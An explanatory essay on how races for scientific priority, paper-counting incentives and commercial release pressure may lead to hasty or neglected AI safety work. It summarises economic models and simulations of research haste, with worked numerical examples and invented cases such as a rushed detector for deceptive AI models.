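# How races for priority and publication rewards affect the care taken over AI safety

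## How credit in science works, and what corner-cutting on AI safety means

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Like other researchers, the people who work on it earn credit by making a result public before anyone else, and universities and companies hire and promote them partly on how much they publish. The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, earn money and standing by releasing those models early. Researchers disagree about how these rewards affect safety. The rewards may lead people to neglect safety problems, study them in a hurry, or release AI systems with too little testing. They may also help, because wanting to be first makes people work hard and publish what they find.

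Concern about hasty science is much older than AI. Charles Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025) cite his remark in *Race to the Bottom*, their study of competition among biologists.

### Why science pays in credit

Priority is the credit that goes to whoever makes a result public first. Scientists have fought over it for centuries, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus and Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier did over the discovery of HIV. The sociologist Robert K. Merton saw such disputes as a clue to how science works. In 1957 he argued that a scientist keeps only one property right in a discovery, "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in it (quoted in the economist Carolyn Stein's lectures, *The Economics of Science*). Merton later collected 264 cases of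 multiple discovery, in which separate people found the same thing. In such cases, the main effect of the winner's work is that the discovery comes sooner, perhaps by only a few weeks.

Merton described the custom and thought science would suffer without it, but he didn't make clear how. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David offered an explanation in several papers, the best known of which is *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, by Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), sets out the argument step by step.

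Knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers want to know what they are getting before they pay, but once they have learned what a finding is, they already have it. This problem is worst for basic research, which may turn out to be useful in fields the seller has never heard of. Any number of people can also use a finding at once without using it up, so charging for it keeps away people who could have used it at no extra cost. For both reasons, markets pay too little for basic research, and governments and foundations fund much of it instead.

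The funder cannot see how hard a researcher is working. It can check that she comes to the laboratory, but not whether she is thinking. If pay depended on effort, a lazy researcher could always claim to have tried hard and been unlucky, so the reward has to depend on results, which other scientists can inspect.

Science rewards only the first result because, once the winner has published, a rival can copy the work and claim to have been nearly there. Nobody can reliably tell an honest runner-up from a copyist, so there is no dependable way to award second and third prizes. A repeated result is also worth less than a new one. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, compares this with mining, where a second ton of coal earns about as much as the first, while a second paper with the same content earns very little. David grants that the second paper has some value, because it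 helps to show whether the first was right. The priority rule rewards this checking poorly, which matters in a field like AI safety, where people may rely on a test or a safeguard long before anyone has repeated the study behind it.

If only winners were rewarded, researchers would carry all the risk, and few people without private wealth would enter the contest. So scientists usually get a fixed salary, often for teaching, and discoveries also earn them promotion, prizes, grants and the esteem of colleagues.

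The arrangement also encourages scientists to share their work, because they have to make a result public to claim it. Without some reward for publishing, they would have good reason to keep their findings to themselves, and nobody else could check or build on them. Disclosure is still incomplete. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that scientists hold back partial results for fear that a rival will use them to reach the bigger prize.

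All this explains why there is a reward for being first, but not how large it should be. Society wants the discovery and hardly cares who makes it, while each scientist cares a great deal. A two-week lead can be worth almost nothing to the public but earn a scientist a professorship. This difference could lead scientists to rush.

### Races to publish, to patent and to release

Two or more teams are in a priority race when they work on the same result at the same time and the first to publish gets more credit. Researchers say the losing team has been "scooped". In a 1974 survey that Hill and Stein cite, nearly two-thirds of scientists said they had been scooped at least once. Companies also compete in other kinds of races, which have different rules.

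| Race | How a team wins | The prize | Who runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority race | It publishes a result first | Citations, jobs, grants, reputation | Students, professors, company research teams |
| Patent race | It files a valid claim to an invention first | A legal right to stop others from using the invention | Companies, and some universities |
| Product race | It releases a product before its rivals do | Customers, revenue, standing | Whole companies |

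Patents share features with both science and business. The inventor discloses the idea, as a scientist would, and in return gets a temporary monopoly on its use. A product race requires no disclosure. A company can win one with a method it keeps secret, or with an idea that a professor published years before, since customers pay for the product and have no reason to care who thought of it first. Coming second is also less damaging in a product race, because a company that releases a month late can still sell its product.

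Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguish science from technology by what people do with a finding, not by its subject. They describe scientists as devoted to adding to public knowledge and technologists as concerned with the private returns from it. By that standard, the same company laboratory can do both science and technology, depending on whether it publishes its findings or keeps them secret.

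A doctoral student normally runs only in the priority race, but a research team inside a company often runs in two races at once, and their demands can conflict. A group at Bell Laboratories discovered the transistor in late December 1947, when by one estimate about twenty-five other organisations could have built one just from knowing that it was possible. The inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, had an interest in publishing quickly to secure their priority. The company wanted time to understand the device well enough to patent it, and kept the discovery secret for about seven months, as Barba Navaretti and colleagues recount.

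Companies that employ scientists still face this conflict. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, model it as a bargain between a firm, which can lose by disclosure, and employees with a "taste for science" who want to publish. That taste seems strong. Stein reports that Scott Stern compared young biologists' job offers and estimated that they would give up about 20 per cent of their pay for more academic freedom. So researchers on a company salary may still want credit for being first. But managers usually decide whether to release a product, and they answer to customers and investors.

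### How machine learning research gets published

Most technical work on AI safety belongs to machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. In most sciences journal articles count most, but computer scientists rely mainly on conferences, where a committee of fellow researchers decides which papers to accept.

Many papers appear first as preprints, which authors post publicly before peer review, usually on the server arXiv. Its staff screen for things like plagiarism, and a paper typically goes up within days. Every preprint carries a date that its authors cannot change, and researchers in many fields accept that date as proof of who was first. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI or on how people use computers. Nine called preprinting a norm of their community. The interviewees' reasons for preprinting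 included fear of being scooped and wanting to be seen among so many other papers.

Researchers establish priority by posting preprints and gain prestige by publishing at conferences, mainly NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year and has a fixed submission deadline. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for decisions. Reviewers had about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June, according to NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, which follow the main timetable. A team whose experiments need until June has to submit without them, find a later conference, or wait a year.

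NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) limits the main text to nine pages, allows an appendix of any length, and requires authors to submit anonymously. Authors may still post a preprint under their own names, so they can claim priority without waiting for the reviewers. They also complete a checklist that covers topics such as reproducibility and social impact. Journals are slower and have no fixed deadlines. NeurIPS (2026) is presenting 88 papers from three journals at its December meeting.

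The reviewers are volunteers, most of them researchers with papers of their own to finish. Their judgements vary a good deal. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) describes an experiment at NeurIPS in which two panels independently assessed the same submissions and disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A repeat in 2021 found the same rate. An author who spends two more months on checks cannot count on the reviewers to notice.

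Novelty is one of the main grounds for acceptance, so the conferences reward priority. NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, although its handbook warns that the bar is high. Acceptance matters a great deal to careers. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes heavy pressure on doctoral students to publish at the top conferences, in a field where output has passed 4.5 papers a year per faculty member. A new assistant professor told Zhou and colleagues that, with annual reviews on the way to a permanent post, "you do want to get your paper out somewhere".

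### Three things that can go wrong

People who say competition is bad for AI safety may mean any of three outcomes. An invented example of each shows how they differ.

Neglect means that nobody works on a problem. Suppose no one knows whether a safety test on a model still predicts the model's behavior after a year of updates. Finding out would take a year of repeated testing, and the answer might be a dull "yes". Students who need several conference papers to get a job all pick something else.

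Careless research means studying a safety problem badly. Suppose a team builds a detector to catch AI models that deceive their users. The team members know they should test it on models from a second company, because the detector may have picked up quirks specific to the first company's models. Then they hear that another group is about to post a similar detector, and they post theirs without running the test.

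The last outcome is a skipped check before release. For example, a company plans four weeks of tests to find out whether its new model would help someone make a dangerous virus. A rival then announces a launch for the following week, and managers stop the tests after five days.

Corner-cutting means skipping checks one knows to be useful in order to save time or money. Honest mistakes don't count, because nobody can knowingly skip a check they have never thought of. The detector team and the company both cut corners, but the student did not, and her published work may be excellent. Her case concerns which problems people choose, and so what economists call a project's potential, which is how important it would be if somebody did it well. The detector case concerns quality, or how well people carry out the project they have chosen.

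Skipping a check is not always harmful. If a team finds a serious flaw in a widely used safeguard, publishing a rough warning immediately may do more good than waiting months to publish a polished paper. The harm depends on what the missing check would have caught and whether others rely on the result before someone does the check.

Keeping the outcomes separate is useful because different people cause them under different rewards. A university could change what it counts in hiring and still have no influence over a launch date. But the outcomes also affect one another. If a company adopts the detector as one of its release tests, it can run every test on its list and still miss a deceptive model.

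### Where the disagreement lies

Four positions recur in this debate, and a person can hold more than one.

- Racing to be first causes haste: researchers who fear being scooped publish too soon, and they do so most on the important problems, which attract the most rivals (Hill and Stein have built a formal model of this).
- Counted output distorts effort: when employers and funders reward the number of papers and citations, researchers choose quick, safe projects and do thinner work, even if no rival is in sight.
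- Competition for credit mostly serves science: it gets people to work hard, to disclose what they find and to look for mistakes in each other's results, on safety as on anything else.
- The commercial race matters more: the most consequential shortcuts happen when companies decide how long to test a model before releasing it, and academic credit has little to do with those decisions.

Nearly everyone accepts that a racing team will sometimes skip a check, but people disagree about how much this lowers quality and whether faster discovery and later correction make up for it. The best measurements come from protein research, where quality is easier to score than in machine learning, so it is unclear how far they apply to AI. People also disagree about whether competition for credit draws researchers towards safety or away from it. If safety papers attract citations and job offers, the desire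 for credit should pull people towards safety problems, which would greatly weaken the complaint that safety is neglected. For companies, the first question is whether they have shortened or dropped safety work when a rival was close, or have only been accused of it. There is also disagreement about whether different rewards would change how researchers and companies behave, or whether only a limit that binds every competitor at once would slow anyone down.

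## The case that racing to be first makes research careless

Darwin felt the pressure to be first. By 1856 he knew that the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace was writing about how new species appear, and he was torn between finishing a complete account of natural selection and publishing a short paper to secure his claim. When a second parcel came from Wallace in 1858, Darwin decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages, and the Linnean Society heard both men's papers that July. The economists Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) tell the story in *Researcher's Dilemma*, a study of when researchers choose to publish.

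Waiting longer improves the work but gives a rival more time to publish first. The argument that racing causes haste starts from this trade-off, which Hill and Stein modeled mathematically.

### How long to wait

In the model, two scientists may work on the same project. Each first has an idea and decides how much to invest in getting started. A biologist might spend time and money trying to grow a protein crystal, while others might write a grant proposal. Investing more raises the chance of starting, with diminishing returns. A scientist who manages to start then chooses her maturation time, m, which is how long she works before publishing.

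Quality, Q(m), rises with m towards a maximum of 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. Projects also differ in potential, P, which both scientists can judge in advance. A finished project is worth P × Q(m), so Q is the share of the project's potential that the scientist achieves.

The first team to publish gets a larger reward than the second. Many earlier models of races assume that the loser gets nothing, but in Hill and Stein's model the loser gets part of the credit. Only the ratio of the two rewards affects the timing, so we can set the first team's reward to 1 and the second team's to s, a number between 0 and 1.

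The scientist does not know whether she has a rival. She knows only the probability, g, that someone else has started the same project. She doesn't know when the rival began either, and thinks any date within Δ months of her own start is equally likely. So she never learns that she is safely ahead and can slow down. She chooses m to maximise her expected reward:

exp(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π + (1 − π)s]

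Here r is the discount rate, the percentage by which a reward loses value for each month she waits, and π is her chance of publishing first. The expression in square brackets is the share of credit she can expect.

If she has no rival, the bracket equals 1. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero then gives a simple rule, in which Q′(m) is the speed at which quality is still improving:

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r

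She stops when another month would improve the work by a smaller percentage than the delay would cost her.

Now suppose there may be a rival, who would take n months. Her chance of being first is

π = (1 − g) + g × [1/2 + (n − m)/(2Δ)]

The term 1 − g covers the case where no rival exists. The rest is the chance that a rival exists but finishes later, which is one half if both take equally long. Each extra month she takes lowers π by g/(2Δ), and losing the race costs her 1 − s of the credit. Setting the derivative to zero again, and using the fact that two scientists in the same position will choose the same m, gives the first-order condition that Hill and Stein derive in their appendix:

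Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(1 − s) / (Δ × [2 − g(1 − s)])

The new term on the right is the extra monthly loss from waiting when someone else may publish. It is zero if there is certainly no rival (g = 0) or if the second team earns as much as the first (s = 1). It grows when a rival is more likely, when the second team earns less, or when the two teams are more likely to have started close together. Because Q′(m)/Q(m) falls as m rises, a larger loss from waiting always means a shorter project.

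### An example in months

An invented example illustrates the sizes involved. Let Q(m) = 1 − exp(−m/6), so that a project reaches 63% of its potential after six months and 86% after a year. Suppose the discount rate is 1% a month and the chance of a rival is 80%, with the rival equally likely to start at any time from six months before the scientist to six months after.

For this Q, the left side of the condition is 1/(6 × [exp(m/6) − 1]). If k is the whole right side, the best m is 6 × ln(1 + 1/(6k)). Without a rival, k is 0.01 and the best m is about 17.2 months. If the second team gets half the first team's reward, g(1 − s) is 0.4. The extra term is then 0.4/(6 × 1.6), or about 0.042, which raises k to about 0.052 and lowers the best m to about 8.6 months.

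| Situation | Extra cost of waiting, per month | Months before publishing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | None | 17.2 | 94% |
| Rival likely, second team gets 80% | 1.4% | 12.3 | 87% |
| Rival likely, second team gets 50% | 4.2% | 8.6 | 76% |
| Rival likely, second team gets nothing | 11.1% | 5.2 | 58% |

Halving the loser's credit therefore has the same effect on the scientist as raising her discount rate from 1% to 5.2% a month.

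This haste doesn't benefit the teams as a group. If both waited 17.2 months, each would have the same chance of winning as before, and the work would be better. But a team that waited alone would risk coming second. The next table shows a team's expected reward when the second team gets half the credit, on a scale where 100 is the reward for finishing first with a perfect result and no delay.

| | Rival would wait 17.2 months | Rival would publish after 8.6 months |
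|---|---|---|
| Team waits 17.2 months | 64 | 48 |
| Team publishes after 8.6 months | 70 | 56 |

Of these two choices, publishing early is better for each team whatever its rival does, although both teams would do better if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hill and Stein also work out the best maturation time for a planner who cares about the result but not about who produces it. It is the same as for a scientist with no rival, here 17.2 months.

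The equilibrium, in which both teams publish after working for the same length of time, does not hold for every set of numbers. If the teams were certain to start almost simultaneously, the formula would imply that both publish almost immediately, with almost no work done. A scientist would then do better to take the full 17.2 months and hope that the rival had never started. Hill and Stein therefore assume that start dates are spread widely enough, as they are in this example.

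When scientists publish depends on what they believe s to be. In the 1974 survey, a third of scientists were moderately to very concerned about being scooped in their current work. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". If two teams think the loser gets half when the true figure is 80%, they publish nearly four months earlier than they would if they knew that figure.

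### Why the most important projects should be the most rushed

So far the chance of a rival has been a fixed number. Hill and Stein's main addition is to explain where it comes from. Before starting, each scientist chooses her investment, I, to maximise

g(I) × V − I

where g(I) is her chance of getting started and V is the expected reward, from the earlier formula, once she has. She keeps investing until another dollar adds only a dollar to her expected reward. Her rival does the same, and his chance of starting is the g that she worries about later. Hill and Stein prove three propositions from this.

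1. When a rival is more likely to enter, scientists spend less time on the project and its quality falls.
2. Projects with higher potential attract more investment, so they are more likely to have rivals.
3. Projects with higher potential are therefore finished faster, and done worse.

The first follows from the first-order condition, since scientists lose more by waiting when g is larger. For the second, suppose that the more important of two projects attracted less investment. It would then have fewer potential rivals, so scientists could take more time over it and expect a larger share of the credit. Since it is also more important, they would want to invest more in it, which contradicts the assumption. The third follows from the other two.

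In the example, if an obscure project has a 20% chance of a rival and the loser gets half, a scientist would spend about 13.7 months on it and reach 90% quality. On a celebrated problem with an 80% chance of a rival, she would spend 8.6 months and reach 76%. The rushed project may still be worth far more to the world. Hill and Stein claim only that it falls further short of what it could have been. They found support for the predictions in data on protein structures and in a survey experiment with scientists from several fields.

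In this model, a project's potential (P) leads scientists to rush only by attracting rivals. It has no direct effect on timing because P multiplies the whole expected reward, which raises the gain from improving the work and the loss from delaying it in the same proportion.

That depends on the model's assumption that a weak result earns its author less than a strong one but never harms them. In practice, an error in a famous paper may harm its author far more than one in a paper nobody reads, which would give scientists a reason to be more careful with important projects. How far this offsets the pressure from rivals depends on how often and how soon other people find the errors.

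The model also treats the two teams as equally able. In *How Do Innovation Races Affect Research Quality?*, a review of an earlier draft, the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette (2021) points out that if teams differ a lot in skill, giving the first team all the time it wants may keep out a better one, which could do more harm than rushing.

### Other models of haste

Hill and Stein built on a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which two researchers have breakthroughs at random times, hidden from everyone else. Each then decides how long to develop the idea before disclosing it, and whoever discloses second gets nothing. All projects in their model are equally important, so it cannot show which ones researchers rush. But their model lets the rate of breakthroughs change over time, which produces a result that Hill and Stein's model does not.

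When researchers get better at having ideas, each has more reason to fear that someone else is already working on the same one, so they publish sooner and quality falls. Getting better at developing ideas makes extra time more valuable, so they wait longer. Quality can even rise while projects get shorter, if better tools let people do more each month. AI research assistants could plausibly have both effects, by suggesting more ideas and by running checks in hours instead of weeks. If so, the net effect on haste would depend on whether idea generation or development improves faster.

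They also find that the more capable of two researchers always waits longer, whether the advantage is in having ideas or in developing them.

In both models scientists calculate their best response. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) dropped that assumption in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*. They simulated a population of scientists who differed in sample size, meaning how much data each collected before publishing. Later generations tended to copy the sample sizes of successful scientists. A larger sample makes a study more likely to detect a real effect, but it takes longer to collect, which increases the risk of being scooped.

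When the simulation rewarded priority, the population of researchers drifted towards smaller samples, and the average study became less reliable and less informative. This didn't require any researcher to be cynical or even aware of the trade-off between speed and reliability, because those with slower habits had fewer imitators. A larger reward for second place weakened the drift, as did requiring more setup for each study regardless of its size, which discouraged running many small ones.

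Larger rewards for negative results (findings of no effect) reduced sample sizes further. A small study often misses a real effect, but the author loses little by missing it if journals reward negative results well.

In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an essay about the project, Tiokhin quotes a reviewer who found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The same criticism applies to Hill and Stein's model. If a model assumes that time improves quality and that the loser of a race gets less credit, it has to predict some haste. The models are more useful for showing what makes haste more or less severe, and for the less obvious prediction about important projects, but they cannot show how much quality science actually loses.

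Under different assumptions, competition can have other effects:

- It may make people wait longer. In Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, in *Negative Results in Science*, each of two players has some evidence about whether a risky project will work. If that evidence is private, a player who finds that the other has not yet moved has to consider that the other may have seen bad news. Both therefore gather more evidence before acting than they would if the evidence were public.
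- It may discourage cheating. Felgenhauer, in *Competition for publication-based rewards*, lets researchers get a publishable result by honest experiments or by manipulation, both of which cost something. Competition lowers the reward they can expect, and manipulation may stop being worth the trouble.
- It may lead to bolder projects. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, study contests in which the most valuable results win, whoever finishes first. Suppose a prestigious journal has room for a quarter of the researchers in a large field. If a paper there is worth twice as much as one elsewhere, half the researchers try for it, with projects that have a 50% chance of success. If it is worth three times as much, three-quarters try, with projects that have a one-in-three chance.

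Gross and Bergstrom's result supports one part of Hill and Stein's argument, that higher stakes bring in more competitors. But these competitors gamble on difficult projects, because finishing early earns them nothing. So the argument about haste applies to AI safety only if researchers are mostly racing to the same result, rather than trying to produce the most striking one.

### A test in the laboratory

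In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, the psychologists Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested whether people give up accuracy for speed. Reviewers approved the study plan before the pair collected the data, which left little room to adjust the analysis afterwards.

The participants were 260 students at Arizona State University. Each saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. They could click on tiles to reveal their colours, at most one a second. The colours were split 17 to 8, 15 to 10 or 13 to 12, so some grids were much harder than others. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents.

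Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student who had played alone. If the earlier student had already guessed a grid correctly, the player had been scooped and neither gained nor lost anything by guessing on that grid.

In this game, a player gains from speed only against a good opponent. A player who is right with probability p can expect 2p − 1 points if she guesses first and (1 − q)(2p − 1) if she guesses second, where q is the probability that her opponent was right. Against someone who is right 90% of the time, she loses nine-tenths of her expected points by guessing second. Against someone who guesses almost at random, she loses about half, and she does best to turn over many tiles and gain from the opponent's mistakes. Hill and Stein's model leaves out this effect of the opponent's accuracy, because the losing team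 gets the same share of credit however poor the winner's work was.

When they had a competitor, students turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their chance of a correct guess fell by about 7 percentage points. In a second version of the game, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so they could also get ahead by working faster. Students facing competition again turned over fewer tiles (3.1 fewer), and their accuracy again fell by about 7 percentage points. Tiokhin and Derex found no detectable effect of competition on how quickly students did the arithmetic.

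This last finding is only weak evidence against people who defend competition on the ground that it makes researchers work harder. Several earlier experiments found that competition increases effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students may have guessed earlier because that was easier than calculating faster. Working scientists have other ways to speed up, such as putting in longer hours or hiring help.

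People also decided more hastily under competition in a separate experiment. In *Decisions from experience*, 277 people could sample their options before choosing one. They took about 14 samples when alone and 4 when competing, and they made worse choices as a result, although sampling so little may still have been a sensible strategy for each player.

Both experiments show that people gather less evidence when the rules reward speed, even for small sums, but they don't show how scientists behave over months, with colleagues watching and a reputation to protect. The students in Tiokhin and Derex's experiment also faced opponents who had not been racing. In a real race both sides can react to each other, which could lead to even earlier guesses or, once everyone has become careless, make gathering more evidence the better strategy again.

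### What a hurried safety team might leave out

None of these models deals with AI safety, so applying them to it requires inference. The basic premise seems to hold. Zhou and colleagues heard about the fear of being scooped, and 13 of their 15 interviewees described a culture of fast production.

The models represent quality as a single number and do not identify which steps a scientist skips. Reports from other fields describe some of these steps. Tiokhin and Derex quote editors at *PLOS Biology* who said many of them knew researchers who had published "before doing all the necessary controls" for fear of being scooped. A postdoctoral astronomer interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) described colleagues who "skip some tests, obvious tests, that they could have done" because the tests take time. The astronomers interviewed were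 talking about pressure to publish in general, which includes more than fear of rivals.

A team in a hurry has the most reason to skip a slow step that readers won't notice is missing, especially if the step might keep the paper from being published. The invented team from earlier, which has a detector for deceptive AI models, could make its result more trustworthy with three checks.

Replicating a result means repeating the whole experiment, ideally with someone else writing the code from scratch. A successful replication adds only a sentence to the paper, while a failed one may leave nothing to publish. Readers can't tell whether anyone tried, so replication is probably the first step researchers skip when they are racing to publish.

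Testing more models would show whether the detector works on other companies' systems. The number of models tested is the nearest equivalent to sample size in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation. A machine learning team can often run thousands of extra test questions in an afternoon, but each new model may need separate access, computing time and adjustments. The team cannot hide the gap, because readers can see which models it used, but it can list the gap as a limitation and leave the extra tests to future work.

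A stronger baseline would show whether the detector beats simpler methods, such as asking another AI model to read the conversation and flag anything suspicious. Reviewers often look for such comparisons, so a team will probably include at least one. The team can more easily save time by doing the comparison less carefully, tuning its own method for weeks but running the alternative once with the default settings. The detector then looks better than it is, and reviewers won't notice anything missing.

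If Hill and Stein are right, this kind of haste should be worst on safety questions that everyone considers urgent and many groups are pursuing, and rare on neglected ones. The student who spends a year finding out whether safety tests stay valid has little reason to hurry, because nobody else is working on the question. If funders made it fashionable, it would get more attention, but each study would probably be shorter.

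A short project is not in itself a sign of carelessness, because speed can be the right choice. Suppose a safety finding loses about 5% of its value every month because companies keep replacing the models it concerns. With the same Q(m) as before, a team with no rivals should then publish after roughly 8.6 months, which is when the racing team stopped in the earlier example. A race would still push the team to publish too early, after about six months.

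The harm also depends on how easily others can finish the work. Ouellette contrasts protein structures, where improving a poor result usually means a new experiment, with an incomplete list of bird species, which the next ornithologist can simply extend. A detector could be like either. If the team releases its code and the method works on models that anyone can download, another group might test it on ten more models within weeks, and early publication would have done more good than harm. If the detector needs access to the inner workings of one company's private model, outsiders cannot run the missing checks.

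## The case that counting papers distorts which problems are chosen and how well they are studied

The argument about haste depends on researchers having rivals, or at least fearing that they do. But a researcher with no rivals can still be in a hurry if her university counts her papers, because finishing one sooner leaves her more time for the next. Critics of counting papers say it affects both how carefully people work and which problems they choose.

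### Effort goes where employers can measure it

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when the opponents would be right.

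In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. They assume that an hour on either task is equally tiring and, unlike most earlier economists, that people enjoy work up to a point. An employee on a fixed salary will therefore do a reasonable week's work and divide it however the employer asks.

Suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week and has no preference between writing new papers and doing checks, such as repeating her own experiments. On a fixed salary, she follows her department's advice and spends 28 hours writing and 12 checking. The department then adds a bonus for each paper, which comes to $3 for every hour of writing. Each hour of checking now means giving up $3, so she moves all 12 hours to writing. She may also work a little longer, but the extra hours go into papers too. Because she has no preference between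 the tasks, she would have stopped checking even for a bonus of three cents an hour.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary and no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and annoying. A builder offered one would save time by taking less care over details. Commercial buyers do include such bonuses in their contracts, because they can specify the quality they want and monitor it.

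Paper counts should therefore do the least harm in fields where an employer can easily judge each paper's quality. Machine learning is probably not one of them, since readers cannot tell whether a team tried to replicate its own result.

The argument also depends on checking taking time away from writing. Some checks make papers easier to write, so rewarding papers encourages them. A researcher who tests her code early may save herself weeks of hunting for a bug, so she will do it whether or not her department counts papers. Counting papers puts at risk the checks that help only the reader, such as trying a deception detector on another company's models.

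### Careless methods can spread without careless people

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), careless methods spread even though every researcher is honest and none responds to incentives, unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee, who notices the bonus and responds to it. The methods spread much as small samples did in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation, except that laboratories gain by publishing more rather than by publishing first.

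The simulation has 100 labs and repeats four steps:

1. Each lab may start a study. Labs that put more effort into rigour take longer over each one and so start fewer.
2. The lab tests a hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. It confirms a true hypothesis 80% of the time. It also wrongly confirms some false ones, and more of them if its effort is low.
3. The lab publishes if the result is positive. Journals do not take negative results on new hypotheses.
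4. One of the older labs closes. From ten labs picked at random, the one with the most credit founds a new lab, which copies its methods with occasional small changes.

A lab's effort, e, ranges from 1 to 100. In each round, a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), and wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability 0.8/(1 + 0.2e). These two formulas are enough to work out what labs with different levels of effort would publish.

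| Effort | False hypotheses wrongly confirmed | Papers per 100 rounds | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (where all labs begin) | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies, but readers cannot tell them from the 60 false ones. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, effort fell towards the minimum and most published findings became false.

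They then gave replication every advantage they could think of. Labs could always publish a replication, for half the credit of a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful labs could earn more on average, but a few careless labs always escaped detection and scored highest of all. The top scorers founded the new labs, so carelessness spread even when it earned less on average.

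*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a later replication of the simulation itself. The programmer rebuilt it from the written description without first reading the original code. The main result held, but the rebuild exposed a coding error that had kept each lab's own replication rate from having any effect. With the error fixed, labs first turned almost entirely to replication, since they could publish it whatever the outcome, and they did it carelessly. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new findings brought greater rewards than replication, which declined again. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught the mistake.

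For real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Across 44 reviews of papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, and it had not improved even though statisticians complained about it throughout. One would expect this if small, quick studies help careers, but also if researchers don't understand power. Smaldino and McElreath accept that their evidence is not conclusive.

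The simulation is a poor guide to how fast this happens. A lab lasts about 100 rounds, so a full run of a million rounds covers about ten thousand lab lifetimes, while AI safety has been a field for perhaps one or two. Selection through the training of students can hardly have changed the field much yet, at least if methods vary as little as they do in the simulation. But people can also copy the habits of successful groups directly, which Smaldino and McElreath expect would speed up the change.

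Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed the assumptions about effort and got a more hopeful result. In their model, a lab that makes more effort also picks better hypotheses, because it has studied the literature or worked out a theory. The share of its hypotheses that are true rises from 1% at the lowest effort to nearly 25% at the highest. A careful lab that begins to cut corners therefore tests worse hypotheses. It still tests them fairly well, so it finds out that they are wrong and has less to publish.

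Careful labs can persist under these conditions, provided the best available methods wrongly confirm no more than about 8% of false hypotheses. The careless outcome is also stable, so which one a field reaches depends on where it starts. Giving every lab good hypotheses regardless of effort does not help, because effort then gains a lab nothing extra. AI safety has little settled theory for predicting which safeguards will work, so it is probably closer to Smaldino and McElreath's case than to this one.

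### Crowding into quick and fashionable problems

When papers are counted, one that took four months earns the same credit as one that took a year, so the student who passed up the year-long study of safety tests could publish three shorter papers in that time. The physicist Peter Higgs, who did his most famous work in the 1960s, said in 2013, "Today I wouldn't get an academic job." Smaldino and McElreath, who quote him, note that this is speculation, and that a young Higgs might well be hired but then not do very well.

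Other researchers add to the problem, because they are drawn to the same quick projects. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that such crowding occurs even when the reward for solving a problem equals its value to society. Their model is mainly about companies choosing what to invent, but they see the same attraction to "hot" topics among academics.

Here is an invented example along their lines. Two problems are each worth 100 to society, and whoever solves one gets 100 in credit. One researcher working on the quick problem has a 60% chance of solving it. If two work on it separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. On the slow problem, one researcher has a 30% chance. The first researcher has chosen the quick problem, and the second must choose between the two problems.

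| Second researcher's choice | Her expected credit | First researcher's expected credit | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the quick problem | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Take the slow problem | 30 | 60 | 90 |

She joins the quick problem because her expected credit is 35 points there and 30 on the slow one. But she adds only 10 points to what society can expect from the quick problem. The other 25 points of her expected credit come from the first researcher, who would probably have solved the problem without her. On the slow problem, her expected credit would have equalled what she added.

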